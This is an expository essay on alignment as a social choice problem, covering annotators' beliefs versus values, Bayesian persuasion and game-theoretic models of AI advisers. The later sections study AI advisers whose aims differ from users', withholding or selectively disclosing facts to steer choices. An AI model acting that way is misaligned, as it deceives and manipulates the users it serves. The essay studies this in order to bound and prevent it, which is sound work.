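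Giving each group a separate answer suited to it would do harm if the groups disagreed about facts. If the true success rate were 50 per cent, this policy would send the 60 per cent who are overconfident to an operation worth 5 to them, when exercises are worth 6. Yet the policy would have a distortion of 1 by the preferences in the data. Distortion calculated from annotators' own expectations is an ex ante measure, with the same defect as the ex ante approval of the duel.

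### The case for social choice methods

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to decide openly which voting method to use, which people to ask, and in what form to collect their views. They expect this to make the system fairer, increase public acceptance, and make feedback on questions of fact more accurate, because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) supports the proposal formally by proving that alignment is a social choice problem if people's utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) likewise treats the training loss as an implicit voting rule.

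Some social choice rules suit a disagreement about aims. Conitzer and colleagues mention rules that pick several answers, which a chatbot could present as a list. A patient could then read the arguments for the operation and for exercises and decide for herself. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods built for diversity may reduce several acceptable answers to one. But if the annotators disagree about the success rate, a list puts a mistaken recommendation beside a sound one.

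Social choice theory also has tools for disagreements about facts. Besides the averages of forecasts described earlier, Conitzer and colleagues mention ways to combine people's judgments about whether claims are true. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want collective decisions at every stage of development, from whether to build a system to how to label its data, and their methods include voting on factual questions. These tools need factual judgments as input, and a preference between two answers is not a factual judgment.

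*Mission Impossible*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives reasons to doubt that any rule can produce a single policy for everyone. If groups make coherent but conflicting moral judgments about the same action in the same situation, no single policy can satisfy them all, apart from degenerate cases. Under stronger disagreement, combining their judgments can produce a policy that suits no group. The paper recommends using several policies, or open procedures for handling the conflict. This recommendation is persuasive for annotators who differ in aims. But a group's judgments can be coherent and still rest on a false belief. The conflict over the operation, for example, would disappear if everyone learned its true success rate.

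### Asking about beliefs separately

The methods that Halpern and colleagues survey start from comparisons or other signs of preference, and none involves separately asking annotators what they believe. Better analysis of the same data cannot fully make up for this missing information. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a person's behaviour is compatible with any values unless we add assumptions about how the person turns values into choices.

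*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows what suitable assumptions can achieve. An annotator wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and she compares two short recordings of it. In one, the robot moves left to the edge of a grid. She will prefer that recording if she thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure. If she thinks the left edge is a dead end, she will prefer the other recording. A method that assumes her beliefs are correct may infer that she likes the left edge for its own sake.

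Marklund and Van Roy instead model her choice as depending on the sum of the reward she sees in the recording and her own estimate of what will follow from the position where it ends. They prove that if such a sum reproduces all her choices, the reward part represents her real goals even if her estimate is wrong. One reason is that her estimate is the same for two recordings that end in the same position, so her preference between them can depend only on the rewards. The proof assumes she expects no position to affect the future permanently, which would not hold for an operation that can leave lasting damage. It also concerns only one person, so it doesn't address how to combine different people's preferences.

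Even small errors in this separation can produce a severely misaligned agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this in a simple case where a person values some states for themselves and others only because they lead to those states.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied annotators' beliefs about the AI agent itself. For example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An annotator who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, but if it drives less well, training on her preference may send it over the edge. In an experiment, changing what participants believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The researchers did not ask participants to report their beliefs and values separately, but the result confirms that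 labels depend on beliefs.

For the patient with the bad back, one extra question would be enough to show whether annotators disagree about the facts or differ in their aims. A developer could ask them to choose between guaranteed partial relief and a treatment with a stated success rate of 65 per cent, which is worth 6.5 to everyone. Annotators who had disagreed only about the facts would all choose the treatment, because they value partial relief at 6. Those who differ in aims would split 60–40 again, because some value partial relief at 5 and others at 8. Like Harsanyi's lotteries, the question works because everyone judges the same odds, provided that they believe the stated rate.

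## Giving voters evidence before they decide

Asking annotators what they believe helps a developer interpret their votes. Giving them evidence before they vote could also change those beliefs. If the annotators who disagreed about the operation's success rate had all read the same convincing trial, they would have wanted the same answer, and any rule that respects unanimity would have chosen it. Good evidence about who shoots better would also stop the duel without anyone overruling the two men, since at least one of them would withdraw.

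Information design studies which information to give people who will then decide for themselves. The designer keeps the social choice rule fixed and chooses only what people learn before they use it. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes this from influencing behaviour by changing people's incentives or by making an outcome easier to achieve. Much of the theory concerns designers with aims of their own, so it also shows how someone can use accurate evidence against the people who receive it.

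### A prosecutor and a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked when a sender who chooses what information comes out can change the action of a receiver who knows the sender's motives. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Before the investigation, both put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full outcome.

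Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with a test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore exactly 50 per cent likely to be guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

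He cannot do better, because a rational receiver's beliefs after the evidence must average out to her prior. If τ(s) is the probability of result s, and μ(s) is the probability of guilt that the judge holds after seeing it, then

τ(s₁)μ(s₁) + τ(s₂)μ(s₂) + … = prior.

The average belief here is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 per cent. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 50 per cent, so a conviction rate above 60 per cent would push the average above 30 per cent.

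Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint. Any set of beliefs with the right average can result from some test, and Bayes' rule can be used to find that test. To make the judge 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 per cent of cases, the test must incriminate an innocent defendant with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The judge gains nothing from the evidence. If she always acquits, she is right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's test, she is right about the 40 she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. A test that fully revealed who was guilty would have made her right every time.

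Some senders would choose to reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobby that can pay for a study to influence a politician, who wants the best policy for society. The lobby's preferred policy is a weighted average of that policy and a fixed target of its own. The lobby pays for a study that reveals everything if the best policy for society has more than half the weight, and for no study if it has less than half, however extreme the fixed target is.

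### Several receivers

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys the extension to many receivers. The designer commits to a rule for sending messages before anyone learns the true state. We can treat each message as a recommended action if every receiver finds it best to follow the recommendation, given what it reveals. Receivers who already have their own information are harder to influence. The designer can also send private messages, which are better for her than public ones unless she wants everyone's actions to match perfectly.

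Suppose three jurors, each with the judge's prior and threshold, decide by majority. If they all see the same result, the prosecutor still gets at most 60 convictions in 100. If he can instead send each juror a separate report, he can do better. He sends all three jurors an incriminating report about every guilty defendant. For each of 45 of the 70 innocent defendants, he sends an incriminating report to two jurors picked at random. Each juror then receives incriminating reports about 30 guilty and, on average, 30 innocent defendants, so she votes to convict whenever she gets one, and the prosecutor gets 75 convictions.

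This works only if the jurors don't think about what the others have seen. A vote to convict decides the verdict only when exactly one other juror votes to convict, and under this scheme that happens only if the defendant is innocent. A juror who realised this would vote to acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends easily to public messages, but not to private messages to people who care about each other's actions, because a juror's vote then depends on more than her own belief about guilt.

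### Winning a majority by splitting the voters

Even a sender who can only publish evidence can exploit differences between voters. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which three voters choose between a proposal and the status quo, and a politician wants the proposal to pass. In each of three equally likely states, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two lose 1 each.

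Without evidence, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so everyone votes against the proposal. With full disclosure, the two losers vote it down. But the politician can run an experiment that identifies only one of the two losers, chosen at random. Each of the other two voters then has a 50 per cent chance of being the winner and expects to gain 0.05, so both vote in favour and the proposal passes every time. All three voters are worse off on average than with no evidence. Their gains and losses add up to −0.9 in every state, so a society that counts them equally would reject the proposal under any forecast, as it would reject the duel. Unlike in the duel, the voters agree on all the probabilities.

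The same thing can happen when everyone would agree if they knew the truth. Suppose Ines, Jonas and their neighbour Marta vote on a canal that the mayor wants to build in any event. These are their invented utilities, with no canal at 0:

| | Success (30%) | Disappointment (50%) | Failure (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 | −1 | −50 |
| Jonas | 10 | −9 | −10 |
| Marta | 50 | −1 | −2 |

All three want the canal only if it will succeed. Without evidence, Ines expects a payoff of −7.5 and Jonas −3.5, so they outvote Marta, who expects 14.1. The mayor then commissions a study with two possible findings. The study reports "The canal will not fail" in every case where the canal would disappoint and in one in five cases where it would succeed. This persuades Ines, who minds a disappointment very little. The study reports "The canal will not disappoint" in every case where the canal would fail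 and in the remaining cases where it would succeed. This persuades Jonas. Marta votes in favour either way, so the canal always passes by two votes to one, and the reported finding is always true.

Full disclosure would serve all three best, because they would build the canal only if it was going to succeed. A unanimity rule would also help, because the mayor would have to persuade both Ines and Jonas with the same finding. The study that served him best would lead to approval in every case where the canal would succeed, two-thirds of the cases where it would disappoint, and none where it would fail. Ines would expect 2.7, Jonas 0 and Marta 14.7, all more than under majority rule.

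Alonso and Câmara proved that a politician who designs the evidence under simple majority rule never leaves a majority strictly better off than with no evidence. If she did, she could mix more bad cases into the favourable findings and still win. Under unanimity, nobody is worse off than with no evidence. If voters also rank the states in the same order and would agree once fully informed, they all prefer unanimity to any weaker requirement. When voters differ more, unanimity may block too many good proposals. In either case, changing the voting rule changes the evidence people receive, so the rule and the evidence can't be chosen independently.

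The voters could instead threaten to reject the canal unless the study reveals everything. Alonso and Câmara doubt the voters would carry out this threat, because a majority that liked a partial result would want to approve the canal anyway.

Full disclosure can also harm a group. If the three-voter example is changed so that in each state two voters gain 1 and the third loses 10, each voter expects to lose about 2.7 without evidence, and all three reject the proposal. With full disclosure, the two winners in each state approve it, so it always passes and each voter loses about 2.7 on average. The same evidence would help any of the voters decide alone, but it harms them here because majority rule doesn't account for the size of the third voter's loss.

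Voters can also mislead each other without any sender. *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (Chingoma and Haret, 2023) models people who want the better option to win and disclose evidence only when they think the wrong one is winning. In one example, three pieces of evidence support option a, and each of three voters holds one. Two pieces support option b, and the third voter holds both. The first two voters therefore favour a, while the third favours b and discloses her evidence for it. Everyone then has two pieces for b and one for a, so b wins unanimously and nobody sees a reason to mention the evidence for a. If everyone had disclosed all their evidence, a would have won by three pieces to two.

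If voters speak up only for options they think strictly better, Chingoma and Haret can guarantee that the better option wins under all their debate rules only if it has at least n times as much evidence as the other, where n is the number of voters. In this example, it would need six pieces. Some rules do better, such as letting b's supporters speak before a's, but an organiser who didn't know which option was better wouldn't know which side to call first.

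### A sender who starts from different beliefs

These examples assume that everyone has the same prior. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) considers a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on her project. The project's benefit to his agency may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85, 10 and 5 per cent, and the bureaucrat gives them 10, 40 and 50. He therefore expects a benefit of 1.7 and puts in that much effort, although she expects a benefit of only 1.1.

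She expects that revealing the truth would reduce his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can instead run a trial that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83, because he then thinks a benefit of 2 is much more likely than a benefit of 1. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the trial will rule out 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8. He puts that chance at only 60 per cent, so he expects an average of 1.7, the same as before the trial.

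The rule about averages therefore holds only when each person uses their own probabilities. Under the politician's probabilities, the trial will probably make an optimistic bureaucrat even more optimistic. Alonso and Câmara show that a sender can gain from persuasion under almost any pair of priors when the action depends smoothly on an expected value and there are at least three possible values. So when people openly disagree, someone who controls the evidence is likely to gain by revealing some of it.

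### How far evidence brings beliefs together

A public body that wanted only a shared forecast could publish everything it knew. Aumann's theorem, which rules out open disagreement between people with a common prior, gives some hope for this. Its proof is short:

1. Take the smallest set of states that Ines and Jonas commonly know to contain the truth. If it is common knowledge that Ines gives a flood probability q, then everything she might have observed within this set would lead her to q. Her probability of a flood, given only the set, is therefore q too.
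2. By the same argument, if Jonas's probability is r, he also gives the flood probability r, given only the set.
3. With a common prior, they must give the flood the same probability within the same set, so q equals r.

The last step fails when people have different priors. Even with a common prior, people can agree without having shared what they know, as Ines and Jonas did at the leaking dam. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Ines sees only one while Jonas sees only the other. Each puts the chance that the coins match at 50 per cent, and this can be common knowledge. Neither can learn from the other's forecast whether the coins match, so they have to exchange evidence too.

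Evidence can still bring people with different priors closer together. Suppose Ines gives heavy rain a 20 per cent chance and Jonas gives it 80. They receive a series of independent signals, each four times as likely before heavy rain as before a dry month. Every signal multiplies both people's odds by four:

| Signals received | Ines | Jonas | Ines's vote | Jonas's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | Hold | Release |
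| One | 50% | 94% | Hold | Release |
| Two | 80% | 98% | Hold | Release |
| Three | 94% | 99.6% | Release | Release |

Jonas's odds remain 16 times as high as Ines's however many signals they receive, but the gap between their percentages shrinks from 60 points to under 6. After the third signal, both vote for a release, because the probability Ines gives to rain has passed 5/6, above which a release is better for her.

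This convergence depends on people agreeing about what each signal means. Older theorems show that people who know how likely each signal is in each state eventually reach the same beliefs. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that even vanishingly small uncertainty about these probabilities can make this result fail. They also identified when a little uncertainty leads to substantial long-run disagreement.

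Suppose Ines and Jonas want to know whether the valley's climate has become wetter, and both start at 50 per cent. They expect a working gauge to record rain on 70 per cent of days if the climate has become wetter and 40 per cent if it hasn't, but they allow a small chance that the gauge is faulty. Over many years it records rain on 55 per cent of days, so they conclude that it is faulty. Ines thinks faulty gauges usually miss rain, which makes this figure nine times as likely if the climate has become wetter. Jonas thinks they usually record rain that never fell, which makes it nine times as likely if the climate hasn't. Ines ends at 90 per cent and Jonas at 10. More readings confirm the 55 per cent but change neither belief. This happens however small a chance of a fault they allowed, because that chance is the same for both climates and cancels out.

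People may also disagree about which facts are relevant. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2020) studies people whose models include some variables and leave out others. For instance, one investor may predict a share price from the firm's accounts and another from past prices. The paper assumes that people share a common prior and that each person uses correct frequencies for the variables in their own model.

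Their simplest example has two variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an event that happens exactly when both are 1. Suppose the event is a flood and the variables are whether the river is high and whether snow is melting. Ines's model contains only the river and Jonas's only the snow. Before either looks, both put the chance of a flood at 25 per cent. If the river is high and the snow isn't melting, Ines says 50 per cent and Jonas says zero. Each learns the other's forecast but ignores it, because it gives information only about a variable that their own model leaves out.

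If the river is high and the snow is melting, both people put the chance of a flood at 50 per cent, although a flood is certain. Any average of their forecasts is also 50 per cent. Mailath and Samuelson show that the right forecast will often lie outside the range of people's forecasts, and that exchanging beliefs will often fail to produce agreement unless the differences between models are trivial. Showing Ines the snow would not help, because she does not think it affects floods. She needs a different model, and the theory assumes that people never change theirs. Exchanging beliefs does bring forecasts close together when people's models have enough in common, even if each person also relies on a bizarre variable of their own.

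### What the sender has to know, and whether people believe it

Information design can remove disagreements about facts that a social choice rule would otherwise treat as disagreements about values. But the sender usually has to know the receivers' priors to predict what a message will do, and a small error can make the message fail. If the judge's prior is 29 per cent instead of 30, an incriminating result from the prosecutor's test leaves her just under 49 per cent sure of guilt, and his conviction rate falls from 60 per cent to zero. If he had allowed for a prior as low as 25 per cent, he would have used a test that incriminates one innocent defendant in three. A judge with a prior of 30 per cent would then convict 53 per cent of the time.

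*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who does not know the prior, and looks for tests that work even when the prior is unfavourable. A sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly can learn her prior. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) gives a language-model platform as an example of such a sender. The sender tries messages that would persuade only receivers whose belief is above some level, and uses the receiver's response to narrow the range in which her prior could lie. Because the receiver may mislead the sender to get better information later, the sender waits before using what it has learned.

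According to Kamenica, Bayesian persuasion also applies only to people who understand how the information was produced and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a variant by Robertson, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge who minds losses more than she values equal gains. He can still benefit, but not if he underestimates how much she minds losses.

Finally, people must believe that the sender reports what the evidence shows. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues either its official report or, with some probability, whatever message the country's leader prefers. Similarly, the judge in the earlier example might suspect that the prosecutor has replaced the test result with an incriminating one. If she thinks the chance of this is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent, she will acquit even when the test itself is perfect. An honest public body that voters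 distrust this much would have the same problem, however good its evidence.

Even a trusted sender can settle only disagreements about facts. If the evidence leads Ines and Jonas to agree on a forecast of 50 per cent, she will still vote to hold the water and he will still vote to release it, so the village needs a social choice rule to decide between the crop and the house. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender cannot affect the receiver's payoffs. Their theory therefore does not cover a message that made Jonas fond of having a lake at his door, which could change his vote without telling him anything about the rain.

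## AI advisers that choose what to tell people

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). A chatbot that advises a user on a decision is a sender like the prosecutor, because it has information the user lacks and passes on only part of it. Its aims may also differ from the user's, because the company behind it may profit from some of the user's choices, or because training may have given it aims that nobody intended.

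### A single adviser

Yachbes and Tardos (2026) asked in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* how much a user can learn from one such adviser. Suppose a company that sells repairs owns an AI system, and Marta asks it which of n repairs her house needs. In the model, the state of the world is a string of n bits, here one for each repair, with 1 meaning the house needs it and 0 meaning it doesn't. Marta guesses every bit, and her utility is the number she gets right. The adviser's utility is the number of bits she guesses to be 1, whether or not she is right.

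Marta and the adviser both know the prior probability of each string. The adviser sees the true string and reports according to a rule it committed to in advance. Marta knows this rule, so she uses Bayes' rule to update on the report, then guesses the more likely value of each bit. If the two values are equally likely, she may guess either.

With one bit, where 1 means guilty, this is the case of the judge who was right about 70 defendants in 100 with or without the prosecutor's test. Yachbes and Tardos proved the same for any number of bits that are independent under the prior. If the adviser uses a rule that is best for itself, Marta gets no more bits right than she would from the prior alone.

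She can gain if the bits are correlated. Let R₀ be the number of bits she expects to get right from the prior alone, and R the most she can expect under any reporting rule that is optimal for the adviser. Yachbes and Tardos proved that R is at most (n + R₀)/2. Since she can always expect to get at least half the bits right, R is also at most 3/2 of R₀. The proof has three steps:

1. For each bit, count one point if Marta guesses correctly and one point if she guesses 1. The total is at most 2 if the true bit is 1, and at most 1 if it is 0. Her utility and the adviser's therefore add up to at most n + P, where P is the expected number of repairs the house needs. The more the adviser gets, the less is left for her.
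2. The adviser can always draw a second string at random from the prior and report both strings without revealing which is true. Marta then finds them equally likely and guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1. This gives the adviser at least (M + P)/2, where M is the most it could get if it could persuade her about each bit separately.
3. An optimal rule gives the adviser at least as much, which leaves Marta at most n + P − (M + P)/2. This equals (n + R₀)/2, because R₀ = n + P − M.

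Yachbes and Tardos also found a six-bit prior under which Marta expects 3.1 correct bits without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. Under the adviser's rule, each report leaves two equally likely strings, for example 100101 and 100110. In that case, Marta knows the first four bits and guesses 1 for the last two, so she gets five bits right and buys four repairs when she needs three.

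The highest possible ratio therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2. She is not guaranteed a gain, because both bounds are for the rule that is best for her among those optimal for the adviser. Even in the six-bit case, an honest adviser would have given her all six bits.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether a user could learn more by limiting the form of an adviser's messages. It also notes that developers can change an AI adviser's utility function through training, which most economic models of senders do not allow. One of the institute's first 60 alignment grants went to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, according to its announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what developers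 should build it to remember or forget. The announcement reports no results yet.

### Competition between advisers

Marta could also ask a second adviser. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, studied when several advisers with different aims can together serve a user as well as one that shares her aims. Their game has four stages:

1. Each adviser commits to a conversation rule, which determines its reply to anything the user might write. A language model with fixed weights is such a rule.
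2. The user learns the rules and decides how to question the advisers.
3. Chance determines the state of the world, some facts that only the user sees, and some facts that all the advisers see.
4. The user talks to each adviser privately, updates her beliefs and acts. Her action and the state determine everyone's utility, including that of advisers whose advice she ignored.

Collina and colleagues look at the game's Nash equilibria, in which no adviser can gain by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. Their main condition is that some weighted mixture of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's. For every action a and state y,

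|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where u is the user's utility, U₁ to U_k are the advisers' utilities, the weights are non-negative and add up to one, and c is a constant.

In a case adapted from theirs, a doctor consults two AI advisers, each owned by a drug company. The doctor cares only about h, the benefit of a treatment to the patient. Each adviser also gains 4 points when she prescribes its owner's drug:

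| | Drug A | Drug B | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | h + 4 | h | h |
| Adviser B | h | h + 4 | h |
| Average of the two | h + 2 | h + 2 | h |

If the drugs are the only treatments, the average is always 2 points above the doctor's utility, so the condition holds with ε = 0. Suppose each drug suits half the patients, and the right drug is worth 8 and the wrong one 6. Without advice, the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone, and adviser A averages 7 + 4 = 11. If she knew which drug suited each patient, adviser A would average only 8 + 2 = 10, so it doesn't tell her. Adviser B would go from an average of 7 to 10, so it does tell her.

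The condition fails once exercises are an option, because both companies lose when a patient takes no drug. The closest fit now has ε = 1. Suppose the doctor knows which drug suits each patient but not whether exercises would be worth 9 or 5, which are equally likely. The advisers know what exercises are worth but not which drug suits the patient, and each can send one report. Without their help, the doctor prescribes the right drug, worth 8, because exercises are worth 7 on average. If both advisers stay silent, each averages 8 + 2 = 10. If either revealed the truth, half the patients would do exercises and each adviser would average 9.5. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and the doctor gets 8 instead of the 8.5 she would get with honest advice.

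### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user which action is best, given everything she and the advisers know. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium her utility is then within 2ε of what that adviser would give her. If she fell short by more than 2ε, any of the actual advisers could switch to the aligned adviser's rule, and she would take the same actions whichever of them switched. The weighted average of their utilities would rise, because it stays within ε of hers, up to the constant. The average can rise only if some adviser's utility rises, so that adviser would gain by switching, and the original situation was not an equilibrium.

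This works only if the advisers take each other into account. In an example from Collina and colleagues, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets the judge's utility when the judge convicts and nothing when she acquits. A defence lawyer gets it only when she acquits, so the two advisers' utilities add up to the judge's. But if each adviser acts as though the judge heard nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the lawyer's evidence leads the judge to acquit every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without evidence. This is not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could raise his average from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth. By the theorem, the judge averages 2 in every equilibrium.

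Another version of the result covers a user with bounded rationality. She honestly reports in every round how good she expects each action to be. After the last round, she picks action a with a probability proportional to e^(λm(a)), where m(a) is its expected utility. A larger λ makes her more likely to pick the best action, and on average the expected utility of her choice is at most ln(number of actions)/λ below that of the best action. In this version, an aligned adviser needs to teach her only roughly how good each action is.

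Honest conversation achieves this if her information and the advisers' are substitutes, meaning each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The two coins in the last section violate this condition because each is useless without the other. The guarantee also requires very long conversations. With two actions and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formulas ensure estimates accurate to a tenth of the utility range only after 600 trillion rounds. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case.

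If a user tests all the advisers and then consults only the best one, neither assumption about information is needed. Her utility in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what an aligned adviser would give her under the same limits on conversation. If it were lower, any adviser could get her to choose it by adopting the aligned rule, and at least one would gain by doing so. An employer that tries several language models before signing a contract with one is in a similar position, provided it can measure how good their advice is.

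Collina and colleagues acknowledge that finding an equilibrium of such a game is computationally hard, and that they assume users draw the right conclusions from everything they hear. They also assume a common prior in their proofs.

### Tests of the mixture condition

In one experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 mini was prompted to answer as an ordinary person, and its scores for 1,000 moral scenarios represented the user's utility. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rephrasings of the prompt, which represented the advisers. The best weighted mixture of the advisers' scores had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single adviser. In a similar experiment on people's average ratings of films, the best mixture's error was about 71 per cent lower, although an unweighted average of the advisers did worse than the best single adviser. Mixtures of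 nine language models' answers also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did.

These results support the theorems only indirectly. The theorems require a mixture that is close for every action in every state, and the average error can be low even when the error in one important case is large. Rephrasings of the user's own prompt are also likely to produce values scattered around hers, though six quite different personas, including a utilitarian and a legal analyst, gave similar results.

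If advisers' errors are independent and average out to zero, enough advisers will probably meet the condition. With three actions and three states, the formula gives 295 as the number of advisers needed to bring ε down to 0.1, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, with 95 per cent confidence. But more advisers owned by drug companies would not help the doctor learn about exercises, because their errors all favour drugs.

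Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for the version in which the user picks one adviser, using three small tables of utilities and up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicted, and often better. In most cases, adding a second adviser made a significant difference.

### Users who want different things

The model has a single user, or many users who share one utility function, but the guarantee can differ greatly between users with different values. Suppose a second doctor's patients dislike taking any drug, so her utility for either drug is 4 points lower than the first doctor's. The average of the two advisers' utilities is now 6 points above hers for either drug and equal to hers for exercises, so the closest fit has ε = 3. The theorem therefore limits her loss to 6 points, compared with 2 for the first doctor in the same market.

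*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users, each of whom needs her own mixture of the providers' utilities. The providers may care about how many people buy a product or vote for a candidate, and may give some groups more weight than others. As the title indicates, personalised advice helps. One possible reason is that a provider that must use one rule for everybody may be unable to improve its advice to one user without changing its advice to the rest.

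Each user in this model acts for herself, so the conditions do not directly cover people who vote on a shared decision. In such a vote, personal advice could do harm, as it did when the prosecutor persuaded three jurors with separate reports. Competition between advisers also doesn't combine people's aims, so a group would still need a social choice rule.

### How much honest agents must communicate

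Reaching a shared view can take a lot of communication even when nobody has a reason to withhold information. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers N agents, some human and some AI, who have to agree about M objectives. Each objective has a finite set of possible states and a function that gives every state a score from 0 to 1. One function might score safety and another privacy. Each agent has its own prior and its own partial information about the true state. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

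Nayebi proves that for some functions and priors, every method of communication needs at least a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this quantity, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that an attempt to encode all human values is intractable, and that developers should look for a short list of objectives on which people agree.

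The formula supports this conclusion only if the list of values is enormous. With 10 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 66 million bits, before multiplying by the unknown constant. Computers can exchange that many bits in moments, though 1,000 people could not do it by talking.

Unlike Aumann's theorem, the result does not require a common prior. Nayebi measures how far apart the priors are by adding up the differences between the probabilities they give each state. For a broad class of methods in which one bit can change the likelihoods only by a limited factor, the minimum also grows with this distance multiplied by the number of states. But Nayebi assumes that the agents update by Bayes' rule and know how each other's information divides the possible states.

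Under these assumptions, the agents always succeed eventually. While they disagree, on the order of N messages are enough for at least one of them to rule out some states. Each agent can rule out states fewer than D times, where D is the number of states. For each objective, the agents therefore need at most on the order of N²D messages before their beliefs fit a common prior. After that, they can converge as people with a common prior do.

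Agents with limited computing power have to estimate each other's expectations by sampling, and Nayebi's bound on the time they need grows exponentially with the number of states. One estimate is 10 to the power of about 19 trillion steps, even for two agents who share a prior, have one objective and accept an ε and a δ of one half. This estimate applies if their conversation must also look reasonably like one between perfect Bayesians. It is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't prove that agreement has to take that long. But Nayebi proves that methods of this kind sometimes need exponential time, for instance when the agents' priors differ only slightly, over a very rare state, which could be a serious hazard.

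The scoring functions are the same for every agent, so these results concern the cost of reconciling beliefs, not values.

### What people infer from a selection

The results about advisers with their own aims assume that users consider why an adviser mentioned one fact and left out another. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) compares a "sophisticated" person, who does this, with a "naive" one, who updates on the facts she sees and ignores how the system chose them.

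In one of their examples, with a number filled in, a system has access to two numbers and can report only one. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The system reports the first number if the sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated person can always work out both. If the system reports that the first number is 1, she knows the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. A naive person who sees the same report guesses 4.5 for the second number. Her average squared error under this policy is 10.25. It would be 0.25 if the system always reported the second number.

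Guo and Spiess also proved that finding the best policy for sophisticated people is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. They recommend designing for naive people instead. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, a system that chose up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, because some mislead more than they help.

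Their system shares the user's aims, but an adviser with other aims can exploit a user's naivety. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who can run extra experiments in private and disclose only some of the outcomes. In an example based on that model, Marta thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her roof needs repair. A test finds damage 60 per cent of the time if the roof needs repair and 40 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The adviser repeats the test until it has found damage twice, and shows her only those two results. If she believes she has seen every test, she raises her estimate to 69 per cent. If she knows what the adviser did, she stays at 50 per cent, because the adviser would eventually have found damage twice whether or not the roof needed repair.

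An adviser may also offer people a new model of how the world works. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a sender chooses which variables to mention and proposes an account of what causes what. A sophisticated receiver accepts that one thing causes another only if the data rule out every alternative. A less careful receiver could adopt a misleading model even if all the adviser's figures were correct.

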